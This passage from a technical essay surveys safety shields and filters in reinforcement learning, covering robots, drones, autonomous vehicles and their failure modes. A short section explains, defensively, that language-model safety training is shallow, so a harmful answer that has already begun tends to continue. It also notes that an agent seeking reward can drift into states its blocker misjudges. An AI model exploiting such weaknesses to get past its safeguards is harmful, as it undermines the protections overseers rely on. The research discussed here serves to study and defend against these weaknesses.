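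Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to follow walking commands without entering a protected area. In a harder version, something pushed the robot at the start of each episode. The table compares their method with a policy trained without any protection, and with a barrier filter that relies on a simplified model of the robot and runs at its strictest setting in both tasks:

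| Method | Safe episodes, walking | Return, walking | Safe episodes, pushed | Return, pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Barrier filter | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH was as safe as the barrier filter and lost less of the return. In the pushing task, the difference in safety could be due to chance, and FAITH had a lower return because the robot gave up its balance to stay clear of the protected area. After a hard push, it fell away from that area and shielded its head and hands. The first row describes a separate policy that never had a filter, so it doesn't test what happens when a filter is switched off.

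### Stepping outside the shield

A shield that learns from data can confine the agent much as Huh and Yang's safest policy did, because at first it cannot distinguish dangerous actions from unfamiliar ones. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore has the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids. Both the shield's model and the task policy learn from the results, so this is one of the few methods that let the task policy experience real danger.

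In the five-cell example with a cautious shield, the robot would choose "left" on 2.5% of its visits to cell 2. In 10,000 visits, it would enter cell 1 about 250 times, which is plenty of practice in a state the cautious shield normally keeps out of training. The shield would then send the robot right unless it made another random choice, so it would fall only about six times.

The shield estimates a range for each unknown probability. If an action carries a risk between 10% and 30% and the designer tolerates 20%, a pessimistic shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one permits it. The main experiments used the pessimistic version and recalculated the shield every 1,000 episodes. In two of five simulated environments, agents that took only actions the shield allowed missed better routes. In others, the extra risk made no significant difference to the reward.

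The clearest measurements of the trade-off come from an environment in which an agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, where the later checkpoints are riskier. The researchers varied how far ahead the shield looked and averaged the results over 100 training runs:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Average reward | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
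| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 30.35 but had a 99.2% probability of crashing. With a shield given the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 with a 4.5% risk of crashing. The learned shield was about as safe with a 100-step lookahead, but the agent then earned less than half as much. Even with exploration outside the shield, some of that difference comes from not knowing the environment.

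Updating the shield more often did not always help. In an environment where the agent had to get past a predator, recalculating the shield every 250 episodes lowered the average reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the risk from 4.5% to 9.7%. A shield calculated early may commit the agent to a poor route before it has seen enough alternatives.

Random exploration also ignores how bad an action might be. Huh and Yang trained an exploratory policy with a limit on its probability of disaster, while this agent is as likely to pick a random action at the edge of the well as anywhere else. On a real machine, an engineer would want the 5% chance of a random action to apply only where a mistake is tolerable.

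### Concentrating the rare moments on the road

Dangerous moments are so rare in normal driving that simply collecting more data is inefficient. The average driver in the United States crashes about twice per million miles. A network therefore has to find a few informative moments among a huge number of uneventful ones, a problem that *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names in its title.

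A year earlier, Feng, Sun and colleagues had tackled this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by removing uneventful moments. Their method estimates how likely a crash is in, say, the next second, discards every step where the danger is negligible, and joins the rest together. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the test car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and caused a collision. The method skips the 28 steps in between, so the learning algorithm connects the crash directly with the two decisions that caused it.

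In that experiment, the learner controlled the eight vehicles closest to the test car and earned a reward for making it crash. The method discarded 99.3% of all steps and learned to cause crashes from the rest, while an otherwise identical algorithm that used all the data made no progress.

Discarding steps adds no experience of danger. If ten of a million steps show an accident, removing 99.3% of the steps and keeping those ten raises their share from 0.001% to 0.14%. The coverage coefficient C and the number of steps N both fall by a factor of about 143, so the error bound for offline learning, which depends on C divided by N, stays the same. But Feng and colleagues prove that leaving out the uncritical steps improves the learning signal by reducing the random variation in the updates without biasing them.

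Feng and colleagues train the surrounding traffic to test cars faster, and they leave training the cars themselves to future work. In their test environment, other vehicles behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. The evaluation then corrects for the extra danger. If a move happens once in 10,000 opportunities in normal traffic and once in 10 in the test, a crash that follows it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

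On a simulated two-lane highway, this reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate from 190 million to about 91,000. The researchers also tested a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each.

Some later methods train the driving policy on concentrated danger. *CurricuVLM* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to analyse the policy's dangerous situations. It then changes the paths of surrounding vehicles to create scenarios that target the policy's current weaknesses, and mixes these with ordinary driving. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) trains the policy against an adversary that disturbs what the car perceives. The paper argues that such adversaries waste effort on harmless moments, so it concentrates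 the training on critical ones. Both methods give the practice to the driving policy itself, which makes them more relevant to a car that may one day have to drive without its shield.

### How far simulated danger carries over

Most of this practice takes place in simulation, where danger may differ from real danger. The difference is likely to be greatest near a failure, such as when a foot slips or a tyre loses its grip, because recordings contain few such moments.

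Dyna-SAuR partly guards against this by treating states where the model's predictions are uncertain as failures, so the filter does not train in them. But those states may include the near-disasters it most needs to handle, in which case it would still lack experience of them. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that safety carries over to the environment only as far as the model is accurate. They tested the learned model in simulated environments, where contacts and friction follow simpler rules than they do for a real walker.

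Zhang and colleagues also ran their policies on a real G1 humanoid. As in simulation, it recovered from a light push and fell away from the protected area after a stronger one. These were demonstrations, with no count of successes and failures. The robot's laser scanner supplied ten scans a second while the controller issued fifty commands, so the controller used each scan for about five commands. The researchers did not measure how much such delays or sensor noise affected safety.

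The track tests by Feng and colleagues usefully combined a real car's steering, braking and delays with simulated drivers around it. The method accurately reproduces the crash rate of simulated normal traffic, so any error in how that traffic behaves carries over into the result. The researchers also left out factors such as weather.

Recovery RL avoids the problem by using real collisions. Its ratio of successes to violations was three times that of the next best method on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to move its tool past 3D-printed obstacles using camera images. This is direct evidence that deliberate failures can help a real machine, although it comes from only three training runs. Deliberate collisions were possible here because hitting a plastic obstacle does little harm.

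Simulated practice is probably still better than none. The CBF-RL humanoid and the distilled drones both worked on real hardware after training in simulation, although the researchers had adjusted the drone tests to fit the model. Before removing a shield, an engineer would need to know how often a policy trained on simulated near-disasters recovers from real ones, and none of these studies measured that.

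### Language models that stop after a bad start

Language models have a similar gap in their training. They write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text so far serves as the state. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) shows that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins by refusing usually continues to refuse, but if a harmful answer has already begun, the training has much less influence on what comes next. Like the robot in cell 1, the model has learned to stay away from danger but not how to get out of it.

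Qi and colleagues address this by training models on recovery examples, in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal. These models were better at stopping partway and resisted several common kinds of misuse more reliably. The task policy itself learns to recover, whereas Recovery RL uses a second policy for recovery.

Later work supports the diagnosis. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the weakness to incomplete learning at later positions in the answer, which is close to a coverage gap. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its method has the model assess the request and make an explicit decision before answering, so that safety depends less on the first words of a refusal.

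The gap in these models arose because changing the first few tokens was enough to make them look safe in ordinary tests, not because a shield kept them away from bad starts during training. The models also have more information about the danger than the five-cell robot has about cell 1. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful answers more clearly as they get longer, at least when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the state there. In that respect, the model resembles the Recovery RL agent whose critic detected the danger before the rescue failed.

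Recovery is also much easier for a language model. It has no momentum, so it can stop at any token, although it cannot take back what it has already written. A bad start in a training text is the same kind of input the model will receive in use, so developers can write thousands of them without using a simulator or damaging anything. An engineer who wants to give a walking robot the same practice has to use either an imperfect simulation or real falls.

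## Keeping the shield on after training

An operator who never removes the shield may not need to close the coverage gap, because the shield keeps the agent out of the states it never learned to handle, as it did in training. A theorem from 2025 also shows that this protection need not reduce performance. However, the theorem assumes a flawless shield, and real shields have to work with estimated models, late sensor data and limited computing time.

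### Why a perfect filter costs no reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of obtaining a safe policy. In the first, an idealized designer picks the policy with the highest reward among those that never break the safety rule. In the second, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes actions without restriction, and a safety filter corrects the unsafe ones. The paper proves that both can reach the same long-run reward, provided the same filter runs in training and in deployment.

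The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which works in every state of the largest possible safe set. If the agent's action is certain to keep the system in that set, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with an action that is. The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment's rules nor the filter changes over time.

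For the proof, let φ(s, a) be the action the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. The filter executes only safe actions, and the policy can have any safe action executed simply by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal therefore amounts to choosing the best safe action:

max over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] ] = max over safe actions b of [ r(s, b) + γ · E[V(s′)] ]

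Here r is the reward for the executed action and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. The left side is the rule for calculating the best values in the filtered environment, and the right side is the rule for the ideal designer's problem. With a discount factor below 1, such a rule has only one solution, so the best values are the same in both. A policy within ε of the best value in the filtered environment is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's value, as long as its actions pass through the filter.

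In the five-cell example, the minimal shield is perfect in this sense. It turns "left" in cell 1 into "right", so both proposals are worth 0.81, the value of the only safe action. The cautious shield is not perfect, because it blocks the safe action "left" in cell 2. This does no harm while the only reward is in cell 4, but if there were a larger reward in cell 1, the robot would never find it.

The proof applies only to executed actions, so a policy that proposes "left" every time it reaches cell 1 counts as optimal, just like one that proposes "right". The theorem is therefore a good argument for keeping the filter, but it guarantees nothing about a policy run without it.

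It also gives little information about how learning reaches the optimum. An algorithm that converges in every ordinary environment with fixed rules also converges behind the filter if its conditions, such as trying every action often enough, still hold. Simple table-based methods can meet those conditions, but neural networks often do not. Action aliasing stalled some training runs by Markgraf and colleagues and by Kushwaha and Biron.

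Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car in an area enclosed by a square wall. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in another it had to drive quickly around a circle. Exact methods can compute a perfect filter only for up to about six continuous state variables, but the car's sensors supplied 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other, so the researchers trained an emergency policy and built two approximate filters around it.

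One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of emergency driving, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. No violations occurred in five training runs on each task. The other filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two methods that had no filter. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. In these tasks, errors in the filter harmed safety more than reward.

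### Policies that learn to work with their filter

An operator could also train the policy without a filter and add one before deployment. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared this with using the filter throughout. Two four-legged robots played a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

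The researchers first trained the filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the game-playing policies with the filter on, without giving them information about how it worked or penalising its corrections. A policy could still learn to avoid corrections that made it lose a game, for example when the filter made the robot brake while its opponent ran past.

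In one version of the game, an attacker had to reach a line before time ran out and a defender had to stop it. The table shows how often each method won against the others, and how often it got through a game without a violation. Four methods trained without a filter, and the researchers tested them both without one and with the finished filter added:

| Training | Wins, no filter in play | Wins, filter in play | Safe games, no filter in play | Safe games, filter in play |
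|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Filter on throughout | not tested | 77.5% | not tested | 87.9% |

Three of the four methods won less often when the filter was added late, and one of those three became no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that the filter constantly interrupted these policies because they kept proposing unsafe actions. In the symmetric version of the game, where both robots tried to score, adding the filter late changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. The policy that trained with the filter won 76.5% of those games, compared with 56% for the best of the others.

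*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes related problems with shields that engineers add at deployment: a robot may move back and forth at the edge of the safe set, or get stuck and never finish its task. The paper's shield looks several steps ahead. If the policy would run into danger, the shield simulates possible routes with its own corrections included and temporarily adjusts the policy's action values. In grid worlds, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best route without retraining. The method needs a model of the environment, and the claim that it finds the best route assumes that obstacles do not move.

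The robot game is good evidence for training and deploying with the same filter. It doesn't show how the best policy would play without the filter, because the researchers never removed it.

### Opponents the filter has not met

Wu and colleagues also extend the optimality theorem to games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can do better in the filtered game by changing only its own strategy, then neither can do better in the original game by switching to another safe strategy. This result applies only when the opponent also plays safely.

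The team therefore tested the policy against reckless opponents too. In the symmetric game, the most successful opponent's win rate against it was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, the most successful opponent's margin was between 54 and 75 points. But all these opponents came from the nine methods in the tournament. The team didn't train a new opponent to beat the finished policy, so the policy may be weaker than the test showed.

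Even with the filter on, the policy broke a rule in about one in ten symmetric games. The filter had learned from an artificial opponent, which may have missed some ways of making the robot fail. In a small grid world, engineers can compute a shield against every possible move by an opponent, as Pranger and Könighofer do for an agent that must avoid being caught. Computing such a shield is impractical for a robot with 12 leg joints and 62 observed quantities.

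A human opponent then played ten rounds in each role against the real robot. The robot scored in seven rounds as attacker and held out in seven as defender, with two violations in attack and one in defence. The next best method succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender. With so few rounds, that difference could be chance, but the three violations confirm that the filter can fail.

The agent can also act as an adversary. In Road Runner, its search for reward led it to situations that the blocker misjudged.

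### When the model comes from data

A formal shield's guarantee depends on its model, and engineers often have to estimate the model's probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimate with a range and designs the shield for the worst value in that range.

Suppose the five-cell robot steps right from cell 1 a thousand times and never slips. A simple estimate puts the chance of slipping at zero, but a thousand tries cannot prove that. If the model contains 10,000 transition probabilities and all the ranges should be correct at once with 95% confidence, each range may be wrong with a probability of only τ = 0.05 / 10,000. After N tries without a slip, the upper limit is

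1 − (τ / 2)^(1/N)

This gives about 1.3% for N = 1,000 and about 0.06% for N = 20,000. The shield therefore has to be restrictive at first and can become less so as data accumulate.

The designer also sets a limit on the probability of breaking the rule during the whole task, and the shield treats this limit as a budget. With a 5% budget, the robot may take an action that is equally likely to lead to a state needing 8% or one needing 2%, because the average is 5%. This is much like the Lyapunov budgets of Chow and colleagues. It also prevents small permitted risks from adding up to more than the limit, which ordinary risk-threshold shields do not guarantee.

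If all the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit. With enough data, the best policy it allows approaches the best safe policy. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues requires safety to be certain, whereas this result allows for a stated risk and an uncertain model.

The researchers tested the method on six tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with a 5% limit on being caught. Shields built from simple estimates often exceeded their limits when data were scarce. The robust shields met their limits but earned less reward until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. The proof is stronger evidence than the tests because each safety estimate came from only 15 episodes, too few to check a 5% limit precisely.

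The data requirement raises the coverage problem again, because the researchers built the shield by sampling every action in every state of the safety model, including actions the finished shield would block. The Pac-Man model has 4,624 states even without the coins, so trying just one action a thousand times in each state would take 4.6 million samples. The researchers collected the data in a simulator, and the guarantee does not cover differences between it and the real world. Unless transitions missing from the data can be ruled out, the method also requires knowing the smallest probability any real transition can have.

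### Late and missing sensor data

Even a shield with a correct model may be working from out-of-date sensor data. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) designed shields for data that arrive up to a known number of steps late. The shield uses the last state it received and the actions it has sent since then to work out every state the system could be in now. It permits an action only if it is safe in all of those states.

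In one test, a simulated car approached a pedestrian who could move one metre in any direction every half second. With a delay of three steps, or 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian could be three metres from the observed position, so the car had to brake earlier. Preparing the shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with the three-step delay. The shields prevented all collisions with pedestrians and with another car at a junction.

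In the pedestrian tests, however, the system occasionally reached a state in which the shield permitted no action. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the model, which divided positions and speeds into coarse steps. Nobody was hit, but the guarantee did not apply in those moments.

Carr and colleagues used a shield that similarly accounted for sensors that show only part of the scene. Both designs depend on knowing the sensor's limitations in advance. If a delay is longer than expected, or a distance sensor sticks at ten metres, the true state may not be among those the shield considers.

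### The cost of checking every action

A shield also has to answer before the next action is due. The joint filter of Gadipudi and colleagues already needed a third of the available time for twenty robots. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computing cost by switching the shield off wherever they can prove that the policy doesn't need it:

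1. They divide the possible inputs into regions and use random samples to find those in which the policy appears safe.
2. A verification program tries to prove that the policy makes no unsafe choice anywhere in each of these regions. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. They merge the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average in one task, into fewer and larger ones that the robot can check quickly.

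In use, the shield runs only when the robot is in one of the unsafe regions. The table shows computing time as a multiple of what the policy needs without a shield, for five policies in each of two navigation tasks:

| Task | Shield always on | Shield on where needed | Share of steps with shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times | 29% to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1% to 62% |

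The savings ranged from 21% to 71%. For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped the proofs to save time, so safety there depended on the random samples alone. For Particle World, the proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy. Each proof applies only to the network it was run on, so an operator who continues training has to repeat the proofs.

The method calls the shield only in regions where the policy may be unsafe, which saves energy and reduces average computing time. Each call still takes as long as before, so the method does not help a robot for which a single call takes too long.

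The proofs may do more than the savings to address the coverage gap. They cover every input in a region, including inputs that never came up in training. They can also reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. The five Particle World policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verification program found inputs that led each one to an unsafe action.

### Outside the safe set

A perfect filter has a safe action for every state in the safe set, but its definition doesn't cover any other states. No policy is guaranteed to avoid failure if it starts outside the largest safe set, as Oh and colleagues prove. The choice of action can still make a large difference there, as it does for the five-cell robot on the slippery floor.

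If the model includes a disturbance, the safe set already accounts for it, but the set can become very small. Suppose a gust may push the five-cell robot one cell to the left at any step, whatever the robot does. Cell 1 is unsafe because a gust can push the robot from there into the drop. Cell 2 is then unsafe because a gust can push the robot into cell 1, and cell 3, where the robot starts, is unsafe because a gust can push it into cell 2. Only the goal remains in the safe set, however rare the gusts are. The theorem no longer covers this robot because it starts outside the safe set.

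Engineers can assume that gusts never exceed a certain strength, but then a stronger one can push the robot out of the safe set without warning. They can also accept a small risk, as in robust shielding. In either case, the system still needs a way to choose an action when none is certain to be safe.

The filters in the car and touchdown experiments have an emergency policy for this purpose. In the touchdown game, the emergency policy trained against an opponent that pushed it towards failure, so it had the practice in near-catastrophe states that the playing policy lacked. Separating the two roles seems sensible because the same emergency policy can serve several tasks. But the emergency policy can have a coverage gap of its own. In the Recovery RL experiments, most violations happened after the recovery policy had taken over.

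### When policy and shield fail together

Even an imperfect shield may seem to offer enough protection if the policy rarely needs it. Suppose the policy proposes an unsafe action in 1% of steps and the shield misses 1 in 10,000 unsafe actions. If the misses are independent of where the policy makes its mistakes, the probability of a violation at each step is

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

or one violation per million steps. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, that is one every 5.6 hours.

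The second factor should be the share of this policy's own unsafe proposals that the shield misses. Engineers may have measured a different figure, the share of misses in a broad set of test cases. Suppose the shield has one blind spot that contains 1 in 10,000 of the test cases. It misses every unsafe action there and none elsewhere, so the test result is still 1 in 10,000. The violation rate now depends on how many of the policy's unsafe proposals fall in the blind spot:

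| Share of unsafe proposals in the blind spot | Violations per million steps | Average time between violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 1 | 5.6 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 3.3 minutes |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 seconds |
| 100% | 10,000 | 2 seconds |

In the last row, the shield misses exactly the cases where the policy errs, so it prevents nothing, even though its test score is the same as in the first row.

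There are good reasons to expect the policy and the shield to fail in some of the same situations. If they learned from the same simulator, a situation missing from it is new to both. If they share a sensor, a wrong reading can mislead both. Training can also steer the policy towards the shield's blind spot, because forbidden actions that earn reward go unblocked only there. A related effect appeared in Kushwaha and Biron's drone filter, whose error margin was reliable for the policy that had collected its data but not for later ones.

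Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the shield its own sensors and training data. They can also measure the shield's miss rate on the policy's own proposals. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 unsafe proposals with no misses. At one unsafe proposal per 100 steps, that would take three million steps, or nearly 17 hours of operation. They would also need an independent way to tell which proposals were unsafe.

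Training the policy to propose fewer unsafe actions helps even if the shield stays on. If the rate of unsafe proposals drops from 1% to 0.1% and the share of them in the shield's blind spot stays the same, every violation rate in the table falls by a factor of ten. A larger correction penalty can reduce unsafe proposals, as in the drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, but the reduction may be smallest in the unfamiliar states where the shield is also weakest.

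The crash of Air France flight 447 is a human parallel. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes of the Airbus A330 as it flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

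The BEA, the French air accident authority, found that pilots had minimal exposure to stalls when they qualified for the aircraft and none in recurrent training. The iced probes had both removed the protection and created the emergency. The stall warning also became misleading, because it cut out when the measured speed fell too low and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

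The comparison is limited because pilots bring far more general knowledge to an emergency than a trained network does. But other crews had lost their speed readings without straying far from their flight path, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had considered the risk under control.
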